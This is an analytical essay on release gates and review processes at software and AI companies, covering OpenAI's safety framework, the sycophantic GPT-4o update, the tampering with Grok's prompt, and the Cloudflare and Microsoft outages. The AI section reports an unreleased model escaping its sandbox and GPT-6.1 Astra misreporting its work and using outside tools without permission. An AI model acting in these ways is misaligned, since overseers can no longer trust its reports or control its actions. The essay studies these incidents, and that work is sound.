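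If Amazon's account of the wiki is accurate, a rule covering AI-written code would not have caught that mistake, because a person made the change. A reviewer might have caught it by recognising that the wiki's advice was out of date. Limiting how far one engineer's error can spread would have helped even if no one had noticed.

### Whether more sign-off helps

A company with overloaded reviewers might respond to an outage by requiring two approvals instead of one. If the reviewers have no more time, each can spend only five minutes on a change instead of ten. Under the earlier formula, each finds 55% of faults, and two working independently find 80%, the same share one reviewer would find in ten minutes.

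In practice the result could be worse. If each reviewer needs two minutes to understand what a change is for, the pair loses four minutes instead of two, and together they find 70%. Each may also rely on the other, as the three people who checked Optus' upgrade procedure may have done. A second approver is worth having when they know something the first does not, such as how the database behaves under load, because they can find faults that the first would miss even with unlimited time.

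Restricting approval to senior engineers makes the shortage worse. In a team of ten, two senior engineers might have to approve everything the other eight write. At the output He and colleagues measured in early 2025, spending ten minutes on each pull request would take each senior engineer about 14 hours a month. At the output of April 2026, it would take 29 hours. If they had only 14 hours, they could spend less than five minutes on each pull request and would find 54% of faults instead of 80%. A senior engineer may well find more in five minutes than a junior one does in ten, but reviewing would also leave them less time to write code and help colleagues avoid faults.

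Extra review helps most on changes that nobody has read. By the same formula, ten minutes of review raises detection from zero to 80% on an unread change, but only from 80% to 96% on one that has already had ten minutes. Amazon's peer review for production access fits this reasoning if such requests are fairly rare, since it adds a first reviewer to actions that can destroy a live system. A rule requiring a senior signature on every AI-assisted change would use most of its reviewers' time on changes that someone had already read. At the company He and colleagues studied, it would have applied to the roughly 90% of pull requests that carried an AI label by the end.

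He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity along with output, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and track which code people no longer read. Automated review, which Cloudflare also uses, can do some of the work, but AI reviewers can also be too trusting. *Counting the Bandages* cites research in which misleading descriptions of a code change made AI reviewers miss faults, and removing the descriptions worked better than warning the reviewers about them.

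A company that wants to exempt a type of change from review also needs evidence that such changes are safe. *Counting the Bandages* recommends a run of clean checks as long as the earlier calculation for runs of successes requires, which is about 300 for an error rate of 1%. A team producing 310 changes where it used to produce 100 can complete these checks quickly, provided it assigns reviewers to them before it stops requiring review.

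## Release decisions for AI models under competition

An AI company checks a new model much as a software company checks a new program, with automated tests, expert review and a trial on a few users. But a software test usually passes or fails, while many tests of a model produce a score that people can interpret differently. The company also decides for itself what score is good enough, and it may lose business to rivals while it delays the release.

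### What a model has to pass

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's gate for risks that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks whether a model could help create biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. A model that reaches "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it needs them during development too.

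OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Evaluators can't safely ask novices to build a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as asking the model to solve problems in laboratory procedures. The scores inform the decision, but OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It treats any single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, because users may find better ways to elicit that ability after release. Careful people can therefore disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached High.

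OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews evaluation results and makes a recommendation. The company's top leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board provides oversight. Those top leaders are also responsible for the company's commercial success, whereas investigators of the Columbia space shuttle accident wanted to take the power to grant waivers away from managers responsible for cost and schedule.

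### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

Most updates to an existing model are too small to raise these extreme risks, so they go through an ordinary review. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. Willison (2025), a software developer, had found the company's first explanation thin but compared this one to a good outage postmortem.

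The update did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because users seemed to like it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

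The A/B test was poor evidence about this fault because people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of rating, so the company was partly testing the model on something it had trained the model to do.

A good A/B test result should reduce concern about an update only if faulty updates are less likely to get one. Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 31% chance of being faulty. If sound updates are three times as likely as faulty ones to do well in an A/B test, a good result lowers that chance to 13%, and a release may seem reasonable. If faulty updates do just as well, the chance stays at 31%. OpenAI's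 mistake was to rely on a test that could not show whether its update had such a fault.

The testers had noticed something, but their doubts were not formal grounds for stopping the release. OpenAI's blocking tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while it measured deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) mainly to track progress. After the rollback, it promised to block launches over such behaviour, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even if the A/B results looked good.

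OpenAI does not mention a rival or a deadline in its account, so the case is weak evidence about competition. The update offered improvements rather than an urgent repair, so delaying it for a few more days of testing would probably have done little harm.

### The change to Grok's instructions

OpenAI's quickest remedy was to edit the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which it did late on Sunday 27 April. Restoring the old model began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Like the fast configuration channels at Cloudflare, the system prompt lets a company change what every user sees without going through the tests for a new model, which is useful in an emergency but dangerous at other times.

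Less than three weeks later, someone used this route at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers users on the social network X. According to the company's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok's replies that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

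xAI said that someone had "circumvented" its existing code review for prompt changes. It promised further measures so that employees could not change the prompt without review, which implies that at least one of them previously could. The review was then a rule that people were supposed to follow, without a technical barrier strong enough to enforce it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. If both explanations are right, the company had about three months to close the gap and did not.

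xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. This lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, but only after it has taken effect, and only if the published prompt matches the one in use. In July, a group of American politicians was still asking which checks xAI had actually introduced. Their letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), also asks whether xAI had followed a different process for the May change than for its other updates.

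### Less time for testing

Competition figured more directly in an April 2025 Financial Times report about OpenAI. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups only days to test its models. Testers of GPT-4 in 2023 had six months, as City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* points out, and some now had less than a week. "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster," said one tester of o3, a newer model, in a passage reproduced by Outsource Accelerator.

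OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It also defended testing near-final versions of a model instead of the version it released. The claim about automation is partly plausible, since software can run thousands of prepared questions overnight.

Some faults take longer to find because nobody has yet thought of the right question. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays a tester's account that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. If testers found such a capability at a constant rate, after two months on average, they would have a 95% chance of finding it within six months but only an 11% chance within a week. If automation made the search ten times faster, the one-week chance would rise to 68%. Automation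 would have to make the search about 26 times faster to match six months of testing in one week. It might do so for known dangers but is less likely to for unfamiliar ones.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company was skipping tests in which evaluators fine-tune a model (train it further) to simulate misuse. OpenAI's framework suggests fine-tuning if the company plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, since anyone could then retrain it. For other models, the framework recommends testing a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. This accounts for users who get around refusals with prompts, but may miss abilities that appear only after further training.

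Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI can now improve models more often, so its evaluations have to keep up. Every covered model goes through automated tests. If the scores stay below levels set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. OpenAI does slower work, such as laboratory studies and expert attempts to misuse the model, if the group asks for it. OpenAI also promises periodic deeper studies to check that the automated tests measure the right things. How often it does these studies matters a great deal, because without them a weak automated test could also prevent the slower test that would expose its weakness.

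### A rule that depends on rivals

Under the 2025 framework, if another company releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's.

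OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once a similar model is available without them. Suppose the safeguards block 100 people who want help with an attack. If all 100 get the same help from a rival's model, the safeguards have prevented nothing, but if 40 give up because they don't know about the other model or find it harder to use, the safeguards have still prevented 40 attempts. The clause is therefore reasonable only when people can easily switch, and OpenAI would have to estimate how many do.

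Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report criticism of the new framework from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. They also note that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, and a High model with good safeguards might have met it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, says the new version has a more sensible structure but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that safeguards work.

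The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival gives limited protection, since OpenAI's could be only slightly stronger. If every company adopted the same clause, all of them could end up just above the least careful one. The public announcement requirement is more useful because it lets outsiders see the standard drop. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so a competitor's release could influence that decision without OpenAI having to announce anything.

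### Writing the rule for a Critical model

In 2025, OpenAI had no safeguards standard for a model with Critical capability in cybersecurity. Its rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified one. It had no such model at the time and said it expected to update its framework before it had one.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, disclosed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting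 the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI described stronger safeguards for the release and had launched the model by 11 September.

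The 2025 rule called for a halt only until OpenAI had specified the necessary safeguards, so releasing the model did not by itself break it. The pause and the cost of monitoring also suggest that OpenAI did more than change the wording. But OpenAI was deciding which safeguards a Critical model needed when it already had one nearly ready to sell. It should have set that standard earlier, just as TSB should have decided which tests were essential long before its migration date. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI set the release date to fit the safeguards or limited the safeguards to meet a planned date.

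A release gate would also have done nothing about the sandbox escape, because the model had not been released. OpenAI later proposed a gate at an earlier stage. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the responses or actions that score well.)

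### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. It argued mainly that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

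An example shows when this argument works. Suppose a company has a model with a 10% chance of a failure that would cost the company £100 million and everyone else £900 million. The company can delay release until it has fixed the problem, but how much it loses by waiting depends on what its main rival does, and the rival is in the same position.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company's cost of waiting | £5 million | £20 million |
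| Company's expected cost of releasing | £10 million | £10 million |
| Everyone's expected cost of releasing | £100 million | £100 million |
| Cheaper choice for the company | Wait | Release |

Each company does best by copying the other, so both may release even though both would prefer that both wait. With these figures, a believable promise by one company to wait would solve the problem, because waiting would then be cheaper for the other too. But if the rival is behind and would lose £15 million by passing up the chance to catch up, it would release anyway, and the promise would cost the first company £20 million.

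Even then, the promise prevents one of the two dangerous releases and saves everyone else an expected £90 million. To justify dropping the promise, Anthropic also has to show that falling behind would do more harm than its pause would prevent. Falling behind might do so if Anthropic's research or example makes other companies safer, but this effect is hard to measure, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the answer.

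Critics did not accept the argument. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The group had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to its newsletter, *AISN #86*.

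Anthropic can fairly reply that openly withdrawing a promise is better than leaving it in place and breaking it when it becomes burdensome. The critics' strongest argument is that a company that drops a promise to pause when rivals are close gives up the protection just when it might be needed, since the promise has little effect while safeguards are keeping up with model capabilities.

OpenAI has also looked for ways to coordinate restraint with its rivals. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with them, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. At the end of November, the company proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared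 safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said its own summer pause had hurt its competitive position, and its proposal did not specify the exact threshold.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes withhold a model despite competition. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

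Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The two may have been closely related, since a model that persists with a task may also be slower to stop and ask.

The decision suggests that OpenAI kept at least part of the promise it made after the GPT-4o update. In April 2025, it used tests of deception mainly to track progress. Seventeen months later, poor results on deception helped stop the release of a flagship model more capable than the one before it.

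OpenAI also had other reasons to be cautious. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, and after a summer of resignations at OpenAI and reports of AI systems acting outside their instructions. In June, the government had already asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Such outside pressure can give a company more reason to wait than to release. The decision on GPT-6.1 was still real, but OpenAI might decide differently under less scrutiny.

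The delay was also short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the announcement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, acknowledges that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Shelving one version is much easier when a better one will soon be ready than when it means releasing nothing for a year. The gate worked as intended if GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed on tests of honesty and permission. If OpenAI had relaxed that standard in the meantime, the gate only delayed the release.

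### What outsiders can tell

Outsiders usually learn about a release decision because the company chose to explain it or because someone inside talked to a journalist. Either way, they seldom get enough information to judge it.

| Case | Who supplied the account | What would help to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | How often testers' earlier doubts had proved right |
| Grok's instructions | xAI | How the employee got past review |
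| Shorter testing at OpenAI | Eight unnamed people | Which tests OpenAI dropped and what replaced them |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The model's scores and the score it needed |

OpenAI commits in its framework to publishing test results and its reasons for major deployments, although it may redact or summarise them. The commitment covers released models, so a model that fails may leave no public record unless the company announces it, as it did with GPT-6.1. Zeff calls that decision rare, but the public can see only the cases that are announced.

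Suppose two companies each consider 20 releases a year. One blocks 20% of them and announces a tenth of those decisions, while the other blocks 2% and announces every one. Outsiders would see each company block about one release every two and a half years, although the first blocks ten times as many as the second. A company that never announces a blocked release may have a gate that is only a formality, or it may fix weak models early without saying so.

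OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside evaluators early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, and in some cases direct access to the model's written reasoning. The evaluators can check whether the company's measurements are sound, but not how much weight executives gave them. OpenAI released GPT-4o after some of its own experts had expressed doubts.

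Legal requirements have also grown since the report on testing times, when former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complained that companies had no duty to tell the public about dangerous capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such documents make it easier to hold a company to its own procedures, but outsiders learn less from them about how it handles a borderline result.

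Published rules are easier to check than release decisions. Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework, note which requirements were removed, and see whether the company had a model close to the old limit when it made the change. The dates show which changes need an explanation, including OpenAI's new safeguards for Critical models and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. They don't prove a motive on their own, because a company may also learn from a new model that its old rule was badly written.

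## Keeping a gate effective and finding out whether it is

After their outages in late 2025, Cloudflare and Microsoft both rebuilt the gates that had failed. Together they raised all three factors in the earlier model, though part of Microsoft's improvement made changes slower for its customers.

### One rollout system for every channel

To raise coverage, a company has to find the channels that lack a staged rollout and give them one. Cloudflare (2025) put this work ahead of all its other projects. It built a system called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and gives it the same staged rollout and automatic rollback as new software. Teams decide what to package, whether a data file like the one behind the November outage or a single control flag like the one in December.

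A shared system makes the next gap easy to close, but someone still has to find it. Cloudflare describes bringing a type of configuration into Snapstone once people have identified it as dangerous, through a risk review or from experience, so a type that nobody has thought about stays outside. Under a stricter design, servers would refuse any change that did not come through the rollout system. A forgotten channel would then stop working, and its owners would soon notice.

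Cloudflare originally planned to cover all production systems by the end of March 2026, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"*. The company finished in April and now says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

### Closing the bypass and paying for it

After the manual cleanup that led to the first Azure Front Door outage of October 2025, Microsoft changed its tools and procedures so that nobody can bypass the protection system, even for cleanup or maintenance. Such work now goes through the same stages and health checks as any other configuration change.

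A gate without a bypass can delay urgent repairs, so engineers need another quick way to recover. Tiwari and colleagues describe a tool that returns the service to any earlier working configuration with one click. Being able to choose the version matters because, in the second October outage, the faulty configuration had already replaced the copy the system kept for automatic rollback.

Microsoft also blocked customers' configuration changes for a week while it added safeguards. When it allowed them again, each change took much longer to reach every site.

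| Period | Time for a customer's change to reach every site |
|---|---|
| Before the outages | 5–10 minutes |
| 29 October to 5 November 2025 | Changes blocked |
| December 2025 | About 45 minutes |
| March 2026 | About 20 minutes |
| May 2026 | Up to 20 minutes |
| November 2026, Azure in China | Up to 15 minutes |

The March figure comes from a later progress report by Tiwari and colleagues, who expected to reach 15 minutes by the end of April. In May, Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* still listed 20 minutes, and up to 40 for a second change made while the first was spreading. The version of the page for Azure in China listed 15 minutes by November. Most of the added delay is gone, but changes are still slower than before the outages.

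Customers noticed the delay, and in February one asked on Microsoft Q&A (2026) whether to switch to Amazon's rival service because clearing old copies of web pages from Front Door took 20 to 45 minutes. A slow rollout also affects customers who break their own websites with a bad setting, since the correction takes as long to roll out as the bad setting did.

For a customer who makes 100 changes a year, a 45-minute rollout adds about 58 hours of waiting a year compared with a 10-minute one, and a 15-minute rollout adds about eight. The second October outage lasted more than eight hours, and being offline is far worse than waiting for a change. The 15-minute rollout is therefore worthwhile if it prevents even one such outage every few years. The 45-minute rollout is harder to justify permanently, and Microsoft always meant it to be temporary.

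### Better detection

In the second outage, servers reported success too early. Microsoft now makes them finish processing a configuration before they report success, and says it can detect this kind of problem within ten seconds at each stage. It also added stages to the rollout and lengthened the pauses between them.

Microsoft also runs a separate process on every server, which it calls the Food Taster, that loads each new configuration before the processes that handle customer traffic do. If the configuration crashes the Food Taster, the update stops and customers are unaffected. This safeguard made the faster rollout possible, because trying a configuration in isolation takes seconds, while waiting for trouble at each stage takes minutes. But the Food Taster handles no customer requests, so Microsoft still needs the canary to catch faults that appear only when a request uses the new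 setting.

Cloudflare tried to catch faults earlier, while engineers are still writing the code. Its engineering rules, called the Codex, are now mandatory for every team. One rule forbids a shortcut that makes a program crash instead of handling an error, as happened in November. An AI reviewer checks code against the rules, and a person also reviews any code that it flags as a possible violation.

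Cloudflare says that if it had enforced these rules earlier, the faulty code behind both outages would have been rejected. This is plausible for the November outage. The December fault had been in the code for years, so a reviewer that checked only new changes would have caught it only if the rules had existed when someone wrote that code. Cloudflare applies the Codex to its entire codebase, which should help with old faults. Enforcement still depends partly on people, since engineers who get many false warnings from the AI reviewer may start approving code despite the warnings without much thought.

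### Keeping exceptions few and temporary

A company can limit overrides, waivers and emergency releases by giving each one an expiry date and a named owner. These limits work best if the exception ends by default. If a waiver renews automatically, its expiry date has little effect.

A company can also give each team a limited number of exceptions per quarter. The team then has to decide which releases need one most, and requests beyond the limit go to someone more senior. Suppose genuine needs arise at random, twice a quarter on average. With a limit of three, the team will genuinely need more in about one quarter in seven. With a limit of five, that falls to about one in 60, but the team could usually add two or three unnecessary exceptions without anyone asking why. The lower limit is probably better, as long as the team can get a quick answer when it reaches it. Teams may also combine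 several changes into one exception to stay under the limit, so the company should count changes as well as requests.

Google uses error budgets to limit releases when a service has been too unreliable. An error budget is the amount of failure that a service's reliability target permits. A target of 99.9%, for example, allows about 40 minutes of complete outage in four weeks. Under the example policy in Google's workbook on site reliability, a team that has spent its budget halts all releases except fixes for security and the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target. The policy allows the team to continue other work in some cases, such as when a company-wide network failure caused the outage. Disputes go to the chief technology officer.

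The policy is useful because the parties agree on the exceptions before anyone needs one. It does little about a team that skips checks and gets lucky, because that team has used none of its budget. A limit on exceptions covers that case.

**Running skipped checks later.** A team that releases an urgent fix without its full tests can run them the next day. Like Yext's seven-day rule, this can still catch a fault, and it also shows whether skipping the tests was risky. If a team runs 40 skipped test suites afterwards and none finds a fault, it may be able to shorten the suite for that type of change. If four find faults, the emergency path is more dangerous than it looked. To make sure someone runs the skipped tests, the pipeline can block the team's next ordinary release until the results are available.

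All these limits work better when the normal path is quick, because an engineer who can join a rollout starting within hours has little reason to ask for an exception. Cloudflare, for example, releases new versions of its system for running customers' programs to free customers first and to its most critical groups more slowly. It started more than 50 of these rollouts in one week in April 2026.

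### Wider emergency access at Cloudflare

Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage can lock out the engineers who need to repair it. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to a few tools. Cloudflare then built backup ways to authorise access for 18 important services. After exercises in small teams, it held an engineering-wide drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026.

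Wider access makes a repair less dependent on one person being available, but it gives more people a way around the normal path. If 200 people can use the emergency path and each misuses it once every two years, there would be 100 misuses a year, compared with five if only ten people had access. The drill shows that people can get in during an emergency. To find out whether they also use the emergency path at other times, Cloudflare would need to compare every use with its list of incidents.

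### Measures and how they mislead

Most of the figures a company needs are already in its records, but each of them can improve while the gate gets worse.

| Measure | Worrying sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | More production changes have no record at the gate | Falls if teams reclassify changes as exempt |
| Override rate | People overrule alarms that later prove right | Falls if a team loosens the threshold |
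| Rejection rate | No rejections in thousands of changes | Rises if reviewers reject trivial things to look strict |
| Waiver age | Many waivers are years old | Resets if a team replaces an old waiver with a new one |
| Failure rate by route | Exceptions fail more often than normal releases | Depends on which changes use each route |

To measure how often releases bypass the gate, a company has to list what is running on its production servers and look for the approval of each item. The gate's log contains only the releases that reached it, so it would show no bypasses even if half of all releases avoided it.

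An average waiver age can hide the oldest waivers. Suppose a team has ten waivers, all three years old, and grants 15 new ones this month. The median age drops from three years to less than a month, although the team has done nothing about the old ones. A better figure to report is the number of waivers past a fixed age, with each waiver's age measured from when the team first failed to meet the waived requirement.

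Failure rates by route are the most informative of these measures and also the easiest to misread. Suppose that 100 real emergency fixes go through the emergency path and 5% of them fail. If engineers also send 300 ordinary changes that way and 1% of those fail, the path's overall failure rate falls to 2%, so misuse makes the path look safer. This could partly explain why the British financial firms described earlier had slightly fewer failures among emergency changes than among others, though the regulator did not suggest it. A company can avoid the problem by comparing similar changes across routes, such as database updates.

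Small numbers also make failure rates hard to estimate. A company with three failures in 200 emergency releases has a failure rate of 1.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. With a year of such data, the company can't tell whether the emergency path is safer than the normal one or more than twice as risky.

Any of these measures becomes less reliable if managers' bonuses depend on it. A team under pressure to reduce overrides can do so within a day by making the check advisory. A reviewer who samples ten overrides a month and checks whether each was sensible will learn more than one who sees only the total.

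### Testing with planted faults

None of those records shows how many faults the gate misses. A team can estimate that by planting faults and counting how many the gate catches.

Suppose a team takes 20 faults from its past postmortems, recreates each in a harmless form and submits them for release. The gate flags 12, so its estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. At a true rate of 36%, the gate would flag 12 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and at 81% it would flag 12 or fewer about as often. Testing more faults would narrow the interval.

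| Faults caught | Estimated detection | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| 240 of 400 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

The decayed gate in the first section had coverage and enforcement of 0.80 each. With detection between 36% and 81%, it would stop between 23% and 52% of bad releases. A test with 20 faults is too small to give a precise score, but it can show that a gate the team believed to be 95% effective is much less effective than that.

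A set of 20 faults is also too small to confirm a modest improvement. If the team strengthens its checks and then catches 16 of 20 new faults, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Repeating the original 20 faults gives a clearer comparison, because the same faults are tested before and after the change. But engineers may by then have written checks for those faults, so the team should also keep some that nobody has seen.

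Planted faults have to resemble real ones. A misspelled setting is easy to plant and easy to catch, while a fault that needs heavy traffic on a particular kind of server is hard to plant or catch. Suppose a gate catches 60% of the faults a team can plant, but a quarter of real faults appear only under production conditions and escape it entirely. If the gate catches 60% of the remaining real faults, it catches 45% of real faults overall.

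The same exercise can test the other factors. The team can submit a harmless fault through each channel, including the emergency path, to see which channels lead to the gate. It can then check whether people hold back the faults that the gate flags. If they stop only nine of the 12, enforcement is about 75%, although a sample of 12 is very small. Someone outside the exercise should have an automatic way to withdraw each fault before it reaches users. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, even if they don't know when, because otherwise they may feel tricked and trust the process less.

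Microsoft runs a version of this test on Front Door. In January 2026, engineers deliberately supplied a faulty configuration. The Food Taster crashed as intended, and the system stopped the update in about five seconds with no effect on customers. In other drills, engineers crash the main process on test servers or simulate failures in several regions. A drill in February simulated the loss of all of Front Door, and critical Azure services moved to their backup without interrupting traffic. Tiwari and colleagues report that the drills also found unusual cases that the design had not handled. The drills are better evidence than a year without incidents, although Microsoft chose the faults and knew what its defences were built to catch.

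### When to remove a gate

A gate that never stops anything may be useless, or it may be deterring careless releases, or the teams may be so good that nothing bad reaches it. Planted faults help show which is true. If a gate catches none of 20 realistic faults, its detection rate is almost certainly below 14%, by the formula used earlier for runs of successes, and the company should repair or remove it.

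If the gate catches most planted faults but few real ones arrive, whether to keep it depends on how much staff time it takes and how much it saves. Suppose a weekly review takes 500 hours a year and the failure it guards against would take up 2,000. The review saves more time than it takes if it prevents more than one such failure every four years, so a year without a catch is no reason to abolish it. If the same review guards against failures that take up 20 hours each, it would have to prevent 25 a year to break even, and a year without a catch would be good grounds for dropping it.

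A company that is unsure whether a gate prevents failures can run a trial, exempting a random half of its low-risk changes for a few months and comparing the failure rates. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, it would need about 2,300 changes in each half. A large financial firm makes that many in a couple of months, but a small company might need years and would have to rely on planted faults and judgement instead.

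Before removing a gate, the company should also check which other checks depend on it. If a team shortened its canary because it trusted the load test, it has to lengthen the canary again before dropping the test. Weak gates may be worth removing even when they take little effort to run. TSB's board was reassured by readiness statements that were based on unfinished work, and might have asked harder questions without them.

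### Whether Cloudflare's repairs lasted

Cloudflare had another serious outage on 20 February 2026, before its repair programme was complete. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, to Cloudflare's network. When a customer wanted a prefix removed, staff did it by hand. Cloudflare considered this risky, so it wrote an automated task to replace the manual process as part of the programme.

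The task was supposed to query a database for the prefixes awaiting deletion. It left the filter blank, so the server returned every prefix and the task began deleting them one by one. In the 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down, it withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes, making the services that used them unreachable. Full recovery took about five hours.

Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not the task running on its own. Cloudflare was still building a staged rollout for the database, so each deletion took effect across the network at once. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that work meant to improve reliability had contributed to an outage. Finishing the staged rollout before automating the deletions would have been safer, though the manual process would have carried its own risk in the meantime.

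Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker, which stops changes that are too fast or too broad. The task withdrew about 22 prefixes a minute. A circuit breaker with a limit of 1% of all prefixes would have stopped it in about two minutes, even if nobody knew what was wrong with the code.

There is little evidence from after the programme. As of August 2026, Cloudflare's page of post-mortems listed no new outage since the company announced it had finished the work. But the page left out the February outage, so a missing entry proves little. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026) counts between 78 and 101 incidents a month on Cloudflare's status page from April to October, with no downward trend. Those counts include minor problems, and they could rise even if the network is improving, because Cloudflare has promised to tell customers about trouble sooner. On 4 November, Cloudflare reported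 a partial outage in 20 locations and did not immediately explain it, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026).

Together these suggest that Cloudflare has so far avoided a repeat of its two global outages. That is encouraging, but such outages were already rare. If they used to happen once a year on average, a seven-month gap would occur more than half the time even without repairs.

### Later outages at Microsoft

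Microsoft had three large network outages in the second half of 2026. As far as the company's accounts of them show, none began in Front Door, so they can't show whether the repairs there worked. They show similar weaknesses in its other services.

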